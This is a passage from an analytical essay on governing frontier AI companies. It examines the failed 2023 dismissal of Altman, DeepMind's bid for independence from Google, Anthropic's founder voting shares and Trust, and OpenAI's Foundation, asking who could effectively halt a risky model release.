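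The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. Musk had asked for about $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and for the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The nine jurors unanimously found after about two hours that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He filed in 2024. Feedbagel's *Jury dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman* reported that two claims failed because he brought them too late, and a third failed because it depended on one of them.

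OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide the central accusation, that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the 2023 board's judgment of Altman. The case does suggest that lawsuits are a limited check on a company's leaders, since even a very rich plaintiff could not get a ruling on his grievance about OpenAI's mission. Lawsuits may also be too slow, because a decision about a dangerous model may have to take effect within days.

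### Why the dismissal failed

The common explanations are the employees' financial interests, their loyalty to Altman, the board's silence about its reasons, and Microsoft's leverage. They could all be true, and the letter is not evidence for one over another, because each would make a long list of signatures likely.

The employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which staff could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that the dismissal put this at risk, and that the sale would go ahead once Altman was back. The motive is obvious and the timing fits, but it is harder to show that the money influenced people, because few would admit it. Comparing employees who had a lot to sell with those who had little would not reveal much, because only about 25 did not sign. Sutskever, who was on the board, has a financial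 stake in OpenAI large enough that Musk's lawyers tried to have the court treat him as a hostile witness. If he already held it in 2023, he is a counterexample, because he still voted for the dismissal.

The best evidence for loyalty is that Brockman, Pachocki and the two other researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before anyone knew how many colleagues would follow. Money does not easily explain their resignations, since each was giving up a position at one of the world's most valuable startups. The evidence is weaker for the other signatories. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and the signatures alone don't show who signed out of fear and who signed out of loyalty.

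Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave the jury a different reason for signing. She wanted to keep OpenAI from falling apart, and feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. At least one person therefore helped defeat the board because she cared about AI safety, which the board existed to protect. Her case resembles that of the Plover engineer who expects her colleagues to leave. It also suggests that support for Altman was below 97%, though nobody can say by how much.

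The board's silence made all this worse. Its public statement gave no example of a lack of candour, and an internal memo told staff that the cause was not "malfeasance". Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about it and called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The trial showed that the directors had at least 52 pages of reasons, so they chose to say little. They may have wanted to protect the officers who had supplied the documents, and a pattern of small deceptions is hard to explain in a press release. Employees had to choose between the board and a leader they knew, without being able to assess the accusation against him.

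It is less clear that openness would have saved the decision. Toner made many of the accusations public in May 2024, and no comparable revolt against Altman followed. But by then he was secure and people had more to lose by opposing him, so the comparison is rough. Disclosing them on the first day might at least have kept Microsoft and some senior staff neutral for a week.

Microsoft had leverage because it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and because its chief executive mediated the talks. Its job offer also made resigning less risky for OpenAI's employees. Before Monday, an employee who threatened to leave was risking her career at the company, but after Microsoft took in Altman and Brockman, she could expect to do similar work with the same colleagues. Campbell's testimony shows that the offer influenced even people who disliked it, because it made the end of OpenAI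 look likely.

But if The Verge's report is right, the directors had agreed in principle to give way on Saturday, two days before either the offer or the letter, so neither can have caused that first retreat. The likelier causes are the early resignations, the pressure from investors and executives, and the directors' inability to explain themselves. The offer and the letter better explain why the directors' second attempt, with Shear in charge, lasted only about two days.

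The board probably lost the first weekend of the dispute because it stayed silent and had not prepared, and Microsoft's job offer then made the staff's threat to leave credible. Money and loyalty both gave employees a motive, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. This does not prove that the staff would have revolted over a delayed release. A delay of a few weeks would have hurt them far less than losing their chief executive, and it would have given Microsoft little reason to hire them.

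### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders had the opposite problem: they had the loyalty and knowledge of an outstanding research staff but no vote. The London laboratory was founded in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, could appoint and remove its leaders.

The founders spent years trying to change this, and they wanted more than managerial freedom. 9to5Google relayed an earlier report that DeepMind, not its parent company, would keep control of any artificial general intelligence it built, meaning a system able to match humans at almost any intellectual task. If such an agreement existed, it covered an invention that nobody had made and did not give DeepMind a say over the money, staff and computers it needed in the meantime.

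*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of how DeepMind's talks about independence from Google ended. DeepMind's managers proposed several arrangements, including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would hold most of its seats. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google rejected the nonprofit structure because of the money it had already invested in the laboratory.

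DeepMind's leaders fail the test at the first question. They could have refused to hand over a dangerous system for use in Google's products, but Alphabet could have replaced them with people who would hand it over. A review board made up mostly of Google executives would not have stopped Alphabet. DeepMind's only real leverage was its researchers' labour, which the fifth question covers, and press accounts of the negotiations include no report of a collective threat to leave.

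DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work after falling behind (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google named no new chief executive for DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, is a senior vice president and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

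Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may have wanted the change. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that he had handed over daily operations about a year earlier, that nobody forced him out, and that he found management unfulfilling. But even on Google's account, Google grants DeepMind its research autonomy and can withdraw it.

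DeepMind also depends on its parent for computing power. The Decoder cites reports that many DeepMind researchers are frustrated by limited access to Google's AI chips, which Google's cloud business sells to competitors such as Anthropic. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips from its parent would struggle to defy it. Formal independence would not have solved this, since DeepMind would have had to buy the chips from Google or find another supplier.

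DeepMind's staff have also had little success with the methods that worked at OpenAI. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful use. Over 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, then asked Pichai in an open letter to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal in June, after months of internal advocacy that he said had achieved nothing. London staff began campaigning for a union. Google has declined to recognise it voluntarily but has offered talks through a British conciliation service.

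The share of employees who signed explains much of the difference. Nearly everyone who could keep OpenAI running signed the letter there. At Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, the 580 signatories were less than 1% of the workforce, and they asked the company to reconsider without threatening to resign together. DeepMind has lost many prominent researchers, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, but they left one by one for different reasons. One engineer told Nolan that Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff. Such departures can win employees more money without giving them any say in what the company does.

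### What has to stand behind a vote

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, its directors could vote but lacked reliable information, so their vote was of no use to them. A year later they had the information and voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but the staff and investors did not support them. Altman returned after five days, though the vote also led to an outside review and a largely new board. Better reports to the directors would have helped with ChatGPT but would probably not have made the dismissal last.

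In November 2023, the directors could have agreed on a successor before they acted, told Microsoft and the senior staff their reasons on the day, and prepared a version of those reasons for everyone else. For longer-term protection, a company could sign a contract that requires its supplier of computing power to keep serving it through a change of leadership and bars the supplier from recruiting its staff for some months. Microsoft might have refused such terms in 2023, and a court in California might not enforce the ban on recruiting, because state law restricts agreements that limit changing jobs. A company could also keep enough cash to survive a few months without new investment, which wouldn't require anyone else's consent.

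DeepMind's leaders had staff and expertise but no vote. Google listened to their proposals for independence for years and then declined. If Google's reported reason is the real one, each year of funding had made independence harder to obtain, so the founders' best chance to bargain for a control right was before the 2014 sale, when Google still needed their signatures.

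## Dividing votes among founders, investors and the public

DeepMind's founders sold their whole company, including all the votes. Founders who sell only part of a company can keep control through dual-class shares, if investors are eager enough to buy that they accept them. Usually, the public buys shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares that carry ten votes each but earn the same profit.

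### How to calculate the gap

If a founder owns a fraction s of the shares, with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, her fraction of the votes is

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If a founder holds 10% of the shares at ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote each, she has 100 votes to the others' 90, or 52.6% of the total. If her shares carry k votes each, she needs more than 1/(k + 1) of all shares to keep a majority, which is 9.1% at ten votes each and 4.8% at twenty.

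She can lose that majority in two ways. High-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, so if she sells half of hers, she has 5% of the company and 34.5% of the votes. She ends up with the same percentages if she sells nothing but the company doubles its number of shares by issuing new ones with one vote each. If the new shares have no votes, her stake still falls to 5% but she keeps 52.6% of the votes. AI companies raise money often and in very large amounts, so their founders have a strong reason to offer new investors non-voting shares.

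A charter can also attach a fixed percentage of the votes to a single share instead of multiplying the votes per share. Anthropic chose this method. The share's owner keeps the same percentage of the votes no matter how many shares the company issues or how few of the others she owns.

### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-member board on which ordinary shareholders elected two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with voting preferred shares elected one, and the Trust elected four. In September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new structure took effect with the listing in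 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T (one share) | The Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
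| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers whatever Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the founders have a majority of the general vote but cannot elect a majority of the board. They did gain a seat, because the investors no longer have the right to choose one director.

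Anthropic's Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the stock exchange, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would be part of the 49.9%, so they would reduce the influence of other public shareholders but not that of the founders.

Class E matters mainly in disputes over the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a planned tie-breaking vote on some issues. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

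### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders' company has seven members: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. They decide by majority, so any four control the Class F votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

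If a majority of Anthropic's founders cannot agree, their Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A votes divide 60 to 40 in favour. The Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60% of the total. By abstaining, a founder with the deciding vote can therefore let the Class A shareholders decide. This power is narrow, but it could matter if the founders disagreed about selling the company.

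The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. Four founders could leave without ending it, and if the majority rule still applied, two of the remaining three would control 50.1% of the general vote. The ordinary shareholders would decide the general vote by themselves only after one of those three left. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

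### What a founder, Amazon and a public investor each hold

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, which he puts at about 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83. Amazon has 14.6% of the shares and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's figures from the final prospectus. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, at the time of the listing (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these holdings imply that about a third of Anthropic's shares are Class N and two-thirds are Class A.

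Class A shares make up about 66% of the company but carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a holder with 1% of the company in Class A shares has about 0.76% of the vote.

| Holder | Share of the company | Value at $83 | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | 1.4% | $20 billion | 1.1%, plus one voice in seven over another 50.1% |
| All seven founders | 10% | $139 billion | 58% |
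| Amazon | 14.6% | $205 billion | None |
| Everyone who bought in the public offering | 6.7% | $94 billion | 5% |
| A fund with 1% of the company in Class A | 1% | $14 billion | 0.76% |

These are estimates, mainly because the 5% is rounded, so a founder's true stake could be about 1.3% to 1.6%. Before the listing added new shares, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that Dario Amodei owned about 2%. Amazon's figure is also slightly puzzling, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. The cap may count only some of its shares.

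The founders' stake will probably shrink a lot, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The seven would then own about 2% of the company in total but still hold more than half of the general vote. With ordinary ten-vote shares, a 2% stake would give them only 17% of that vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away as much as 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling share. Founders can sometimes also keep the votes of shares they give away. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement, which let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

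### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta has the standard arrangement. In early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, held about 13.6% of the shares, nearly all with ten votes each. The formula gives him 61% of the votes, which matches his reported voting power. Meta's directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he has enough votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. In practice, he can lose the job only if he agrees to go or if the directors can make his return too damaging.

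Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together had about 6% of the shares and slightly more than half of the votes in 2025. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has no such block, so the board can dismiss him if the founders do not object. Unlike Meta, Alphabet therefore has someone above the chief executive who could remove him. But Page and Brin have to agree, because neither has a majority alone.

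SpaceX's voting structure resembles Meta's. Before the company took over xAI in 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, held roughly 42% of its shares and 79% of its votes.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Their share of the company | Who could dismiss the chief executive and make it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg, with 61% | 13.6% | Nobody without his consent |
| Alphabet (2025) | Page and Brin, with just over half | About 6% | The board, if Page and Brin accept it |
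| SpaceX (before the xAI takeover) | Musk, with about 79% | About 42% | Nobody without his consent, if he can elect the board |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Any four of seven founders, with 50.1% | About 10% for all seven | The four directors chosen by the Trust, unless the founders and employees overrule the Trust |

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder has more than half of the votes for directors in the general election. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors. The term fits Anthropic less well than Meta because Anthropic's controlling holder chooses fewer than half of the directors.

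Outside shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sue, or propose a resolution to embarrass the company into changing course. State law affects how easily they can do either. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and in 2025 Texas gave its listed corporations new ways to limit both. A company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. It can also require shareholders who submit proposals to hold at least $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, to have held them for at least six months, and to solicit holders of at least two-thirds of the votes. Under a federal rule adopted in 2020, $2,000 of shares held for three years was enough to put a proposal to a vote.

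In a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the shares costs $30 billion. Requiring a stake that large to sue on the company's behalf would leave such lawsuits to its very largest shareholders, who are often business partners or index funds reluctant to sue. Limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals are optional, so anyone assessing a Texas company has to read its charter and bylaws to learn which it has adopted. Someone with 79% of the votes hardly needs limits on proposals to win a resolution. Those limits matter more for what outsiders can learn, because even a proposal that loses shows how many outside shareholders are unhappy.

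### How outside shareholders have voted

When a company's controlling holders oppose a proposal, the overall result understates its support among other shareholders. If the controlling holders cast a fraction c of all the votes, support among everyone else is the overall percentage divided by 1 − c.

In 2019, shareholders of Facebook (now Meta) voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. It received less than 25% of all votes but about 83% of the votes cast by outsiders. Shareholders have since brought similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and the founders have enough votes to defeat them every time.

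The votes on AI were closer. In the spring of 2024 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. The proposal received about 17% of the vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. If every Meta shareholder had voted, Zuckerberg would have cast 61% of the votes, and 17% overall would mean 44% support among outsiders. But some outsiders never vote. If 88% of all votes were cast, including all of his, outside support was about 55%. The same calculation for Alphabet gives 37% to 44%.

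Roughly half of Meta's outside votes favoured Arjuna's proposal for more disclosure of an AI risk, but the founder's votes defeated it. This counts against the view that shareholders always push a company towards less caution. But a report on misinformation costs investors very little, and the proposal did not ask them to give up revenue or delay a model. Their vote is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if safety became expensive.

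If every Class A holder except the founders supported a proposal at Anthropic, it would still receive only about 42% of the vote. Such proposals are usually advisory, so even a majority would not bind the board. Directors can still learn from the result how other shareholders view a proposal, provided that the company publishes enough detail to separate the founders' votes from the rest.

### The case for founder control

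Suppose a listed AI company delays a new model for three months because of a worrying test result, and its shares fall by a fifth. If the company has an ordinary voting structure, a hedge fund could buy a stake, argue that the board is wasting money, and run its own candidates at the next annual meeting. A rival could offer to buy the company at a high price. The directors know this in advance, so the threat can affect their decision even if nobody acts on it.

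A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore both threats. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic wanted the extra votes to help protect its founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The company describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

A small stake also means that founders lose less money by being cautious. If a delay cost Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion, a founder with 1.4% of the company would lose about $140 million, or $28 million after giving away four-fifths of the shares. Both sums are large, but small compared with the $20 billion that each founder's holding was worth at the offer price. A founder who cares about the public at all might accept that loss, whereas a fund that exists to earn returns has clients who would object.

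This argument is strong for Meta, where the founder's votes are the main defence against angry investors. It is weaker for Anthropic, because the Trust already elected four of the seven directors before the listing. A hedge fund could have won the other three seats and still been outvoted. The Class F share adds protection for those three seats and lets the founders block a merger or charter change that needs a general vote. It also gives the founders more power against the Trust, an effect unrelated to outside investors.

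A company must also pay its bills, however its votes are divided. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. That cash would cover the year's payments even if revenue fell sharply, so for now it probably helps make a costly delay possible as much as the Class F share does. The later commitments are much larger, and Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps selling its models or raising money.

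Founders who are free from shareholder control won't necessarily use that freedom for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its registration statement. He also concludes that the company would slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. A prospectus is a sales document, so it may understate what the founders would do. But competition from other laboratories can push founders to release models early even when shareholders have no power over them.

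### The case against founder control

Founder control also protects bad decisions. In 2022 Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value while its virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion. Investors publicly urged Zuckerberg to spend less on it. He cut 11,000 jobs that November, so the falling price had some effect, but the division lost even more the next year. Advocates of founder control want a founder who will defy the market at such a cost in a safety crisis, but a founder could also defy it to release a model that everyone else thought too dangerous.

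A small stake limits a founder's financial loss from recklessness as well as from caution. A founder with 1.4% of the company bears 1.4% of the financial loss when a rushed release leads to lawsuits, and people outside the company bear the physical harm. If she would enjoy being first to build a very powerful system, or believes her company must build one before a worse company does, the prospect of losing a few hundred million dollars may not stop her.

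Outside shareholders are a poor substitute for a safety regulator, but they can remove a chief executive who has become erratic or dishonest. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says Class A shareholders may have little practical influence at Anthropic. Wise adds that they must trust the founders' stewardship because they cannot vote to change it.

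Seven founders can check one another better than one founder can check himself. Dario Amodei needs three of the other founders to agree with him before he can direct the Class F votes, whereas Zuckerberg can direct his votes alone. But the seven have worked together for years, two are siblings, and most of their wealth presumably depends on the same company, so they are likely to share some blind spots. Four of them can also outvote the other three and all public shareholders combined.

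Whether founders should have extra votes depends mainly on whether their goals are closer to the public's than outside shareholders' goals are. At a company whose founders have shown that they will give up money for safety, the extra votes probably help. But investors have to accept the structure before the listing, when founders have rarely had to give up much money for safety, and it then lasts for decades, during which the founders' views and circumstances may change. Founder control is therefore safer when someone else can dismiss the chief executive. Someone else can do so at Anthropic and Alphabet, but not at Meta. At Anthropic, however, the founders could remove that check if enough employees joined them.

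### Why share returns do not settle it

Shares with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

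According to Ritter's figures, which go back to 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This is evidence against the claim that unequal votes usually ruin shareholders, but it does not show that the votes caused the gains. Founders can demand extra votes when investors are competing to buy, and investors compete hardest for companies that already look likely to succeed.

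The figures are even less informative about safety. A company's return does not reflect harm to people who cannot make it pay compensation, or risks that have not yet led to an accident. If careless testing caused a disaster once every fifty years on average, a careless company would have a 94% chance of operating for three years without one. Its shares might do better than a careful rival's over that period because it had launched sooner.

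High returns might even count slightly against the safety argument, because shareholders should earn less, at least for a while, if founders are using their votes to make expensive sacrifices for the public. But few of the companies in Ritter's data faced that kind of choice, so the data cannot show how founders would make it. Better evidence would be a list of times a controlling founder delayed or cancelled a profitable product for safety's sake, compared with what companies without a controlling founder did in similar circumstances.

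### Expiry clauses

The usual compromise is a clause that ends the extra votes after a fixed period, when the founder's stake falls below a set level, or when the founder dies or leaves. Investor groups such as the Council of Institutional Investors have long favoured a seven-year limit, extended only if the other shareholders vote for it. A seven-year limit at Anthropic would end the founders' control in November 2033. Anthropic instead tied the Class F share to the number of founders who remain, and neither Meta nor Alphabet has a fixed end date.

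A fixed date for ending a founder's control gives everyone a chance to reconsider, but nobody can know in 2026 whether 2033 will be a calm year or a crisis. A founder who is about to lose control may also rush to finish a project before then.

A minimum stake makes sense in most companies, because founders who have sold their shares no longer share the shareholders' losses. At Anthropic, it would penalize the founders for keeping their pledges to give to charity. With a threshold of 5%, for instance, they would lose the Class F votes if their donations took them below it. A better rule would count donated shares toward the minimum, as long as the founders had no power to vote them.

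Anthropic's clause avoids that problem but lets two founders hold control when only three remain, the minimum it requires. Raising the minimum to five would mean that at least three always had to agree. The company could also require the founders to be unanimous once fewer than five remained, which would send more disputes to the ordinary shareholders.

Whoever writes such a clause must also decide who gets the power afterwards. If the extra votes expire, ordinary shareholders gain control of the general vote, and the pressure the founders were supposed to resist returns. Letting those shareholders decide whether to renew the extra votes has a similar weakness, since they are most likely to refuse after a founder has cost them money, whether through bad judgment or caution. Plover could give the renewal decision to its charity, which gains nothing from a higher share price. The charity would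 need to know why the founder made her most expensive decisions, so the charter should also entitle it to the test results and board papers behind them.

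## Letting a trust or a nonprofit choose the directors

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body like Plover's charity the power to choose directors. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. OpenAI's arrangement took its present form in October 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026. There is little record of how either works under strain, so any assessment has to rest mostly on their rules.

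### Who elects the directors

Anthropic planned a body of this kind from its first investment round in 2021, and in 2023 it gave the Trust a special class of shares, Class T. The Trust's power would grow in stages until it elected a majority of the board, within four years. Anthropic said it was phasing in this power because the design was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company often works best when few people share in governing it. Zinner reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. The founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, decide the other three seats.

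The right to four seats helps only if the trustees fill them. Jay Kreps, the first director they chose, joined in 2024 and resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in late October. The Trust's other three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Christopher Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

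That left the board with the Trust's three directors and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust had no working majority for more than five months. In that time Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting share and prepared to list its shares. The trustees may have been waiting for the right candidate, but they went without their main power while they waited. Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so Anthropic's could guard against this by allowing the directors the Trust has already elected to cast the vote of any empty Trust seat.

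OpenAI's rule is simpler. The Foundation holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. They give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and also the power to remove them. Microsoft and the other investors elect no directors. A vacancy at OpenAI therefore cannot give directors chosen by other shareholders a majority, because the Foundation also appointed every remaining director.

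### The seat that employees can decide

The Trust has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the Trust's nominee for this "designated" seat, or the Trust's removal of its occupant without alleging misconduct. The company's employees then vote on the matter.

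The trustees need the designated director's vote for a majority of four on the seven-seat board. Suppose they want a new chief executive. Their other three directors agree, but the designated director sides with the founders' three, so the proposal fails by four votes to three. The trustees then try to remove the designated director without cause, but the committee objects and the employees vote to keep her. Unless the trustees can show misconduct, they remain one vote short. This is probably why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

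This check depends largely on who sits on the nominating committee. Boards normally choose their own committee members. If Anthropic's does, a Trust with four loyal directors could fill the committee with people who would approve its choices, and the employees would never vote. The check matters most when the designated director has already turned against the trustees, or when one of their seats is empty.

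There is a good argument for asking the employees. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors learned how their staff felt only after dismissing Altman. A vote beforehand would have warned them. A secret ballot would also have measured opinion better than the employees' open letter, which some may have signed out of fear. According to the TechCrunch report, Anthropic's rules seem to give its employees the power that OpenAI's employees took for themselves.

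The employees have their own interests, though. Most presumably own shares that would fall if the Trust's directors halted an important launch, and they may want to please the managers who set their pay. Rijo found that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a rival, but this rule prevents only the most obvious conflict of interest. Employees also cannot call a vote if they think the trustees have chosen someone too lax about safety, since a vote takes place only when the committee objects.

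### Who chooses the electors

Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members themselves. Zinner reports that they appoint new members by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

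Neil Buddy Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in late October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic announced as a trustee in January, was no longer listed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the company filed publicly for its listing, and expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

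Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who contributes little, but they also make the Trust easier to capture. If a simple majority decides renewals, three trustees who agree can replace the other two within a year and then choose every future member. Capturing a five-member body with staggered five-year terms would take much longer, because only one seat would come up each year. A vacancy can also cause deadlock, because four trustees who split two against two cannot fill the fifth seat or replace a director.

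The Trust has also moved away from technical AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, and the original group included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in that field. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for such work. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training could still appoint a director who has it, but so far they have preferred experienced executives. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready, but he would still rely on others to tell him what a model can do.

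The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and most of them govern the company they are supposed to oversee. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, every Foundation director also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Altman sat on both, so he had a vote in appointing the directors who could dismiss him. If the Group's board approved a reckless release, the Foundation would have to rely largely on the same people to hold that board responsible.

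In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He has also been a trustee at Anthropic, so he has held office under both designs.

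Christiano is a non-voting observer at the Group. He has a vote at the Foundation, which can appoint or remove the Group's directors, and on the SSC, which can halt a release, but in both places he needs to persuade colleagues. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and argues that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. His record supports that description, and when he joined he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

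Christiano remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of the appointment he will recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of competitors' models. The government therefore loses one of its best qualified evaluators for that work.

### What the electors own

Anthropic wants its trustees to be "financially disinterested". The Trust's share pays nothing, so the trustees lose no money if a delay costs shareholders $10 billion. This removes an obvious motive to favour a launch. But learning what the company is doing takes effort, and trustees gain little from that effort beyond the satisfaction of doing the job well.

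Even so, the trustees must still consider the shareholders. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic says the goal is to make sure the company responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects.

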